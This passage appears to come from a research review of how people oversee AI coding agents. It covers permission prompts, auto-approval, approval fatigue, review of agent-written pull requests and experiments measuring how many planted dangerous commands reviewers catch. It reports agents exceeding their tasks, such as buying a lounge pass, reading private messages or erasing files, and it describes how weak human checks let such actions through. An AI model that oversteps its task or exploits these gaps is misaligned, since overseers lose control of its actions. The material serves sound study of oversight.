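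Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow interpreters such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so an agent that is allowed to run Python can in practice do nearly anything. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they cover all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent permissions this broad, and if they cover only those who wrote a rule, about a quarter of all active users did.

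A narrow rule that automatically approves a repeated request can be sensible. A developer who has approved the same code formatter 30 times learns nothing from the 31st prompt. Allowing all Python commands to avoid prompts about one test script is much broader, because the rule also covers programs that delete or upload files.

Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had ever switched approval prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The 62 percent includes people who once exempted a single harmless command, so the 25 percent is a better guide to how often people work without approval prompts. With prompts off, users have no approval decisions to make, so any human oversight has to take another form.

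### Changing the method of oversight or giving it up

Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study suggests that as people gain experience with an agent, they may oversee it more by interrupting it than by approving each action. The study followed people who had signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

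Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent as it works. New users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The evidence does count against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention, because people who never looked at the screen would not interrupt more often.

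The evidence is weaker on whether the interruptions make up for the lost approvals. Anthropic published the two trends as separate averages over all sessions at each level of experience, so the interrupted sessions may be mostly the ones where prompts are still on. Users who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day since September, and may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the product's default settings steer new users toward approval.

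Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). Another 17 percent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent the user had already received enough help, and in another 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves.

The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns may not make up for the refusals lost when users switch permission prompts off. If a turn produces three prompts and the user refuses each with a probability of 3 percent, the user refuses something in about 9 percent of turns. Switching prompts off removes all of those refusals, while the interruption rate rose by only 4 percentage points. This calculation is rough because the number of prompts per turn is invented, and an interruption may deal with a bigger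 problem than a refusal does, though it may also come too late.

Live monitoring also requires someone to be present. A developer can easily watch a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people would watch a screen that long. In the separate sample of customers' agents, a person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic's classifier tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true shares may be lower.

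People can also be right to step in less often as an agent improves. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Interviews offer some support for both readings. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Most of this would not show up in a count of their answers to permission prompts. But the developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight.

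Better data could settle much of the disagreement. Anthropic could compare how often individual users interrupt on similar tasks before and after they switch prompts off. It could also check whether interruptions came before or after the harmful step, and whether users who work without prompts read the changed files before accepting them. The most direct evidence would be a count of harmful actions that nobody stopped or reversed. Independent graders could count these in random samples of actions from sessions with and without prompts, not knowing which were which. If users had successfully changed how they oversee the agent, no more harm would get through after they switched prompts off, allowing for the difficulty of the tasks.

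### What developers say about their own decisions

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could often choose several answers, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

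Of the respondents, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. When asked about their attention in general, 70.1 percent said they pay close attention, so some evidently think they can be attentive without reading every request carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, because people tend to describe their own habits favorably.

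One interview participant described worrying about permissions at first, then seeing the same kinds of request repeatedly until "I stopped caring". The same person said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". The first remark may reflect habituation or growing trust, but the second is about volume. Even an alert, distrustful developer has time to read only a limited number of requests.

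Most respondents look more closely when a request would write or delete something or give the agent higher privileges (76.6 percent), or when it is unexpected (63.6 percent). Nearly all (98.1 percent) are more willing to grant read-only access. A majority would never let an agent see sensitive data or act with administrator rights. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it works only if each request shows what kind of action it is. A user can then approve hundreds of file reads with little scrutiny and still be careful about deletions.

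The survey also found that people oversee a running agent in different ways. Of the respondents, 69.2 percent interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary, 52.3 percent check the result at the end, and 50.5 percent set limits in advance. But 40.2 percent sometimes let it run with little active monitoring, which one interviewee described as crossing their fingers. So some people change how they oversee the agent and some give up, and the same person may do both at different times.

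Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference. Some tools learn from past decisions which actions a user would allow. If the user approved 40 similar requests because they were tired or late, the tool would learn to permit something they had never considered. The conclusion seems sound even though the study relies on participants' memories and on volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, who may have stronger opinions about permissions than most developers.

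### Prompts that nobody can judge

Some permission prompts lack the information a person needs to answer them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. Most came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Agents overwrote source code, erased home directories and leaked passwords. Of the reports that mentioned whether the user could recover, 40 percent described permanent loss.

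Zhong and colleagues found that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. A few cases belong to both groups.

An approval prompt can be uninformative because it is hard to read. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense one-line script that checked for the file, made the replacement and then searched for both words. An experienced programmer could work through it in about a minute. One option was to approve the script and not be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place.

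Other prompts stay uninformative however long a person looks at them. Like `npm test`, the command `python3 setup.py` runs a script that the prompt does not show. Zhong and colleagues also describe what could happen when an agent proposes `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program. If an outside package in the project is malicious, its build script can read the user's private login key and change their shell settings, but the prompt looks the same as it would if every package were safe.

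The harmful and harmless versions of such a prompt look identical, so the reviewer's d′, the signal detection measure of how well someone can tell two cases apart, is zero. Deciding case by case therefore adds nothing, and the best policy is to approve all of these prompts or refuse all of them, depending on how often they are harmful and how serious each kind of mistake is. Rest, training or a stronger sense of responsibility would not help a developer judge from the prompt alone. To do better, the developer would have to read the scripts of every package in the project.

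These reports cannot show how often approval fails. People publish accounts of erased drives, not of the times they refused a bad command, and 83 of the 290 reports describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The 80 auto-approved cases make up 28 percent of the collection, close to the 25 percent of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off. Comparing these percentages cannot show whether switching prompts off adds risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and nobody knows how many sessions they came from. User review was also rarely the only cause. The AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 cases, and weaknesses in the software that runs its commands and applies the permission rules contributed to 218.

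### More agents and less time

Developers increasingly run several agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organization who did this regularly for *ParallelPilot*. Eight of them typically ran three sessions at a time. On average, the 14 estimated that they spent 45 percent of their coding time on parallel sessions, almost as much as on work with a single agent. The study sought out people with this experience, so the figures are weak evidence about developers in general.

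Most of the participants had started running parallel sessions to fill the time they spent waiting for one agent to finish. They could have used that time to watch the agent or read its changes. One participant, who ran five or six sessions at once, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Others missed requests for input or lost track of which session was working on what. A permission prompt then arrives while the developer is thinking about a different task, and they have to recall what this agent was supposed to do before they can judge whether the command fits.

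The agents also produce text faster than anyone can read it. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with a normal reading speed of about 5. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads, and three running at once write roughly 19 to 26 times as fast. The real gap is smaller because agents pause to run commands, but the developer still has to choose what to skip.

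Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention, and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. With it, the developers completed tickets (small assigned tasks) at a 63 percent higher rate, and the peak number of agents they supervised at once rose by one on average. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Better tools for keeping track can thus let one person supervise more agents without making each agent's work easier to judge.

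Deadlines have a similar effect. One developer, describing a three-hour deadline, told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." The developer generated the code, tested it and shipped it when it worked. Another often approves requests without much thought when in a rush. Both knew they were checking less than usual, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning about approval fatigue.

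Evidence on formal output targets is harder to find. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Those users may have been more productive to begin with. A manager who counts pull requests will see such a gain within weeks, but a dangerous command that somebody should have refused may never show up in the count. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the same worry in programmers' blog posts and Reddit discussions. One programmer wrote that an engineer with 200 AI-written changes to review in one work cycle is "skimming, not reading". These are opinions, some of them from companies that sell review tools, but they describe the same pressure to get through more work that the officers described in the Lavender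 case.

### How quickly AI-written code gets through review

A human reviewer normally approves a pull request before it is merged into the shared code. This approval differs from a permission prompt because the work already exists and the reviewer can take time to read it. Reviews also leave public records, so researchers can measure what happens as the number of requests grows.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from the same open-source projects over the same period. Among merged changes that a person made with an AI agent, 79 percent had received no comment or review from anyone else, compared with about 20 percent of those made by people alone. The difference in merge time was greatest among contributors who had no earlier code in the project. Their AI-assisted changes were merged in about four hours on average, compared with nearly four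 days for changes written without AI.

Much of this gap may have innocent causes. Gao and colleagues excluded comments by the person who submitted a change, so a change counts as unreviewed even if a project member requested it from an agent and read it before merging it. They also suggest that people give agents the easier tasks. When agents submitted changes from their own accounts, fewer than 2 percent went in without human feedback, the changes took 2.4 days on average, and reviewers rejected almost half. Reviewers apparently give changes from an unfamiliar machine account a normal review, but often don't review changes a colleague made with an AI tool.

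*On Autopilot?* extends AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) uses the same collection and reports that 84 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents, with the caveat that a maintainer can inspect a change without leaving a comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging, but changes from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments on average than human-written ones. Faster merging alone doesn't show that reviewers looked less closely.

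Human review may even be becoming more common. Agarwal and colleagues traced the full history of projects in a different collection and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written changes. But for 40 percent of the agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work, whereas 21.5 percent of human-written changes were self-reviewed. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

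Even if more changes get a review, each reviewer may become more lenient. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes in AIDev between January and July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

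Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the data best. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect as thoroughly as before, whereas these reviewers commented less. The argument is not very strong, because reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed. If the agents' code had improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall without any loss of care. The median time before a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean a longer queue, slower reading or both.

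Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed up on the same reviewers in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, testing whether their comments became less substantive. They measured variety of vocabulary, the number of references to specific code and whether a comment asked for something concrete, and none of these declined as reviewers gained experience. This is some evidence against habituation, because reviewers who had started to rubber-stamp might leave vaguer comments. It does not rule habituation out, because a reviewer can write a precise comment on one change and approve the next three unread. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know how many defects the approved changes contained in the early and late months, and neither study measured code quality over time.

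## How many bad actions human reviewers catch

The simplest way to measure a catch rate is to plant a bad action. The researcher replaces an ordinary request with a bad one, makes sure approving it does no harm, and records whether the reviewer rejects it.

Planting defects could also have shown why the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied approved more agent-written code over time. If the reviewers had kept rejecting defective changes at the same rate, that would have suggested the code was improving, while a falling rate would have suggested laxer review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, which it calls habituation testing, for agents that are supposed to act only with human approval. It argues that if the approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the firm claims in its policy.

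A good test also includes harmless actions, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches 100 percent of the bad ones. The bad actions should be about as rare as they are in real work, since people look harder when they expect planted ones. But if one action in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer has to answer a thousand prompts to produce a single result, so most researchers plant far more bad actions than a reviewer would normally see.

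### One dangerous command per tester

Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, just one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

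Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases where the testers and the classifier disagreed. The other figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
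| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so neither had an easier set. The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. Blocking every command that either rejected would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5 percent. At their overall catch rate, they would have refused about 16. Presumably the commands that got past the classifier looked less alarming to people too.

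The testers had little reason to be careful. They weren't working on their own projects, so they could reasonably approve a command that would only erase a disposable test environment. Under the formula for the best decision criterion, a reviewer who loses nothing by a miss should never refuse. Developers with their own files at risk might well catch more. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which probably raised the catch rate. The testers' skill is also uncertain. Anthropic calls them "professional testers", but they are "paid developers" in a chart caption that Willison (2026) reproduces.

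As with the approval rates, Anthropic had an interest in the result. The company designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If most of the planted commands were of these kinds, the experiment favored the classifier. It also didn't test whether users can spot a harmless-looking action they didn't want, which is the judgment they are best placed to make. The announcement doesn't give the number of harmless commands that the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment, so some of the classifier's advantage could come from greater caution.

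Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11 percent of bad actions. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks through malicious text. The result for human reviewers also needs independent confirmation. Weak incentives probably don't explain all of the 75-percentage-point gap between the reviewers and the classifier, but the reviewers' 13.6 percent catch rate is a poor estimate of how many bad actions developers catch on their own machines.

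### Overreach and the rule "ask"

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and the tidying up afterward. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

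One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions an AI model passed on to them, which included all seven overreach actions. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Model decides what to ask | User-written rules |
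|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, the people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the people with rules and the second group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

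The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. "Allow" and "never" settle a decision in advance, whereas "ask" sends each action in the category back to the user when it comes up. "Ask" protects users only if they then refuse, though it may have looked like the cautious middle option. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

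"Never" would have worked best for private information, because every such action in the simulated day was overreach. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and only ten of the 35 chose it. A firm rule can also block necessary actions, as "never" rules did 11 times across the group. Some participants also changed their minds. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular overreach action but had chosen "ask" for its category. When asked, they approved 24 of those actions.

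It is less clear why people with rules approved so much more. They saw prompts only in categories where they had chosen "ask", so the prompts in the third group went disproportionately to people who hadn't forbidden the action, which could inflate the 67 percent. This can't explain the lower blocking rate, which counts all seven actions for everyone, including those that a "never" rule stopped. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the problem, but Yan's data can't test this.

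Some of the "misses" may also be actions people wanted. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. The task didn't ask for the call, but many travelers would welcome it. Excluding the call, the group's catch rate would be about 68 percent. Yan's figures therefore measure how often people kept the agent to its assigned task, not how often they stopped harm.

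The study has other limits. The money and messages were imaginary, and the exercise took about 11 minutes. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone. The original sample had only 16 people in that group but gave a similar result, with a 25-point gap between the rules group and the group that decided every action.

The model removed eight harmless prompts for the second group, so overreach made up 70 percent of what its members saw, compared with 39 percent for people who decided everything. The second group still caught slightly less overreach, though the difference could be chance. The day was too short for much approval fatigue to develop, so removing prompts could prevent little of it.

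### Defects in finished code

A reviewer who inspects finished work has more time and evidence than one at a permission prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills used this extra time and evidence. Each participant had a coding agent write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

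Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4 percent). Most of those who missed a defect had checked something. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the automatic checks, but they often repeated the supplied example or told the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

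Only 35 cases included a test that could expose the defect, and in five of those the participant didn't understand the result. Participants recognized the defect in the other 30 but fixed it in only 26. Two more participants found and fixed a defect by other means. Requiring developers to run tests before approving a change would have done little for most participants, since they were already testing.

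Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Making the repair probably accounts for part of the difference. Skill also seemed to matter. The six beginners fixed 17 percent of their silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups are very small. Success rates varied even more by task, from 8 to 75 percent.

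Participants improved in the second round, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, which is prompt feedback that developers rarely get at work. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks addressed the actual requirements. One participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Practice and suspicion may both have contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

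Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how often participants fixed a silent defect after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 (50 percent) when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that failure briefly makes people more careful and that a single success is enough to undo this. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and two more repairs would have raised the rate to 27 percent. Also, participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed about 39 percent, so if the extra care simply wore off, the rate should have fallen back to about that level, not far below it. Chance or differences between the six people seem at least as likely to explain the drop.

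### Confidence after a miss

Participants in this experiment left a silent defect unrepaired in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence stayed about as high in the second round, even though they had seen their earlier mistakes.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of an agent that operates a web browser. The display, tested in the last of three studies with 12 people each, set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Some justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

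Participants in all three of Yan's groups likewise felt highly in control, including the group that let most of the overreach through. A company therefore has to test its reviewers, rather than ask them, to find out whether they catch bad actions.

### An agent on manipulative websites

In a 2025 experiment cited in Hossain and colleagues' study of approval prompts, people oversaw a browser agent on websites designed to mislead users. Each of the 16 sites had one trick, such as a pre-ticked box consenting to data sharing or an important condition hidden in the small print. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They watched a recording of the agent and could pause it, let it continue, or skip the rest if they disagreed with what it was doing.

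Averaged over the 16 tricks, people avoided 72 percent when working alone and 85 percent when overseeing the agent. Much of the second figure is due to the agent, which in an earlier test had avoided 11 of the tricks by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, people avoided an average of 33 percent alone and 54 percent with the agent, so they still failed to avoid nearly half of them when the agent paused for confirmation.

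Oversight helped partly because participants became cautious. Some stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided tricks they had not recognized. But participants also tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and they reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone. Only about 11 people saw each trick in each condition, and they used fictional personal information, so the averages are rough.

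### Why the catch rates cannot be pooled

Catch rates range from 14 percent to about two-thirds, partly because the reviewers' tasks differed so much. The table also includes Hossain and colleagues' plain prompt and a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026). Players of the game approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure.

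| Study | Decisions per person | Share that were bad | What reviewers had to spot | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One session, sometimes 50 prompts or more | One prompt per session | A clearly dangerous command | 14% |
| Yan, every action | 18 | 39% | An action outside the task | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 12 | 50% | An action the user had forbidden | 45% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 6 tasks | 33% with silent defects | A defect, which they also had to fix | 39% |
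| 2025 browser experiment, where the agent asked | Up to 5 | 100% | A manipulative design | 54% |
| scalex.dev | About 10 | 34% | A threat, under time pressure | 66% |

Pooling all the planted cases from the first four studies gives a catch rate of 25 percent, because Anthropic's testers far outnumber everyone else. Weighting each study equally gives 39 percent. Neither average describes a real group of reviewers or predicts what a developer will catch at work, where the mix of actions is different again.

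The game's players caught 88 percent of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, while Anthropic's testers caught 14 percent of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. The players knew that their job was to find threats, and about one command in three was a threat. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study and had no particular reason to expect a dangerous command.

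Rarity probably explains only part of the gap. The hypothetical reviewer who has a d′ of 3 and considers both mistakes equally bad would catch 90 percent of dangerous actions at the game's base rate, and 58 percent if only one action in 50 were dangerous. A reviewer with a lower d′ would see a larger drop. The testers also had no warning and no personal stake, and the two sets of commands may have differed in difficulty, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

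Wording and context also changed the results within a single study. In the game, the most commonly missed threat was `npm run analyze`, which 65 percent of players approved. Like `npm test`, it runs a script whose contents the command doesn't show. The game printed the malicious script in the agent's log just above the prompt, but most players didn't use that information. The data come from the game's developer, who presents them as observations from a game rather than an academic study.

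Hossain and colleagues varied the prompt more systematically, with 80 volunteers in four groups. The catch rate rose from 45 percent with a short description of the action to 57 percent when the prompt also gave the exact details, and to 68 percent with the user's original instructions and a full log. It was 76 percent when the same information was organized around the action's combined effect, but the adjusted difference between the last two groups was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 8 to 14 percent. Sensitivity (d′) increased from about 1.3 to 1.8, so the better-informed reviewers were better at telling bad requests from harmless ones as well as more suspicious.

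Reviewers can achieve a high catch rate by being cautious, but a catch rate alone doesn't measure the burden on developers when safe commands are blocked, so a false-alarm rate is needed too. In the game, 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a command that clears out old build files 45 percent of the time, though developers routinely run it.

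No experiment in the table put reviewers' own money, files or customers at risk. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study explained, "These tasks felt low stakes, so I did not feel the need". Real stakes may make reviewers more careful, but in ordinary work they aren't taking part in a study and bad actions are much rarer, which may make them less careful.

### Fatigue and the low starting level

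Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue.

But the drop accounts for only about 36 of the 910 wrong approvals, or 4 percent. If all 1,053 testers had kept to the early rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. The drop would matter more for someone who uses an agent all day and answers most prompts after the fiftieth. Even at the early rate, though, that person would approve 83 of every 100 dangerous commands, instead of 95.

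The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If the timing depended on how quickly testers moved through the session, those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

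The low catch rate at the start may partly reflect fatigue from before the experiment. Testers who had used coding agents, or had dismissed cookie notices and security warnings for years, could have arrived with a habit of approving, which a break during the session wouldn't remove. They could equally have missed bad actions because they didn't expect danger, didn't care about the test environment or didn't understand the command.

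The other experiments offer little further evidence of decline. In the game, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands and then more toward the end, but by then they were running out of time. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts and Hossain and colleagues' only 12, which is too few to show what happens after 50. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants nearly doubled their success rate between the first round and the second, after they saw the results of their earlier work.

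## When asking for more approvals makes an agent less safe

If reviewers become less reliable as requests pile up, a company could stop more of an agent's dangerous actions by asking for fewer approvals. Whether this works depends on how quickly people tire and how well a monitor can pick out the actions worth asking about. But even a developer who never tires has good reason to skip some prompts.

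### What reading a prompt is worth

Reading a permission prompt pays when

p × d × L > c.

Here p is the probability that the action is dangerous, d is the probability that a reader would notice the danger and refuse, L is the loss that a refusal prevents, and c is the time it takes to read the prompt. Suppose that one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, that a developer who reads carefully catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones, and that a wrong approval takes ten hours (36,000 seconds) to repair. Reading a prompt then saves an average of 1/2,000 × 0.8 × 36,000 = 14.4 seconds. If reading it takes 20 seconds, the developer loses time on average.

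These numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the result. The same check would save time on average if a wrong approval wasted 14 hours. It would never save time on a command like `npm test` if the danger is in a script that the prompt doesn't show, because d is then zero. The probability p also varies between prompts, and a glance at the prompt gives some indication of it. If one deletion in 100 is dangerous, reading a prompt that proposes a deletion saves 288 seconds on average. Most of the developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they look more closely at requests to write or delete something, which this calculation supports.

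Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applied similar reasoning to security advice. If an attack hits 1 percent of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, a precaution that takes every user more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does. Herley estimated that if users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, that time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from such fraud. On this view, people who ignore security advice are making a reasonable choice.

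In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested whether people weigh effort against risk. They invited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account that paid out up to $5 in real money. Participants learned how likely they were to lose the money to a simulated hack and how much an extra login step would protect them. About half made the better choice, given the value of their time, which is no better than chance because there were only two options. The better evidence that people weigh risk is that they chose well more often when the risk was high. They also tended to stick with their first choice when they played again under different conditions. Developers at a permission prompt have a harder task, since nobody tells them how large the risk is or how much checking would reduce it.

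So far, L includes only the developer's own loss. Suppose the same mistake also takes up 90 hours of colleagues' and customers' time. Reading the prompt now saves everyone together 144 seconds on average, about seven times as long as the reading takes. The developer's share is still 14.4 seconds, which is less than the reading takes, so someone who considers only their own time will skip a check that is worth doing. Herley describes a similar gap in online banking, where banks absorbed almost all of the stolen money and customers had little reason to protect it. An employer can narrow the gap by treating review as part of the job, so that a careful check doesn't put a developer behind on other work.

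Unnecessary prompts also make other prompts less useful. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) argues that every false alarm or needless request leaves people with less attention for other warnings. Designers of the programs that ask don't bear this loss, so they have little reason to ask sparingly. One remedy the paper discusses is a tax on using people's attention. *Queue & AI* (2026) considers how long other tasks wait while a reviewer checks an AI output. In its model, a reviewer should check an output only if the apparent risk of an error exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises when attention is scarce and falls when errors are more harmful or checks are more effective.

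### A reviewer who tires

In these calculations, d stays the same however many prompts the developer has already answered. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, lets it fall. Turan, an independent researcher, models a reviewer whose reliability, or catch rate, is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews, loses two percentage points with each further review, and never drops below 20 percent. With C = 25, reliability is 50 percent at the 50th review and reaches its minimum at the 65th.

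Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, including 10 dangerous ones at even intervals. If the reviewer with C = 25 has to review all 200, their average reliability is about 38 percent, so they catch about 3.8 of the 10. Suppose instead that a monitor sends the reviewer only 40 actions, 8 of them dangerous, and lets the rest run. The reviewer's average reliability over those 40 reviews is 94 percent, so they catch about 7.5. Two dangerous actions run without review, but the total number of dangerous actions that get through falls from 6.2 to 2.5.

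Reviewing the smaller set catches more dangerous actions only if the monitor chooses the set well enough. For the reviewer to catch more than 3.8 dangerous actions in 40 reviews, the set must contain slightly more than four, which in practice means at least five. A random set of 40 would contain two on average. The table gives the break-even point for other set sizes.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Average reliability | Dangerous actions needed to match full review | Dangerous actions in a random set |
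|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 94% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 65 | 75% | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 56% | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 38% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

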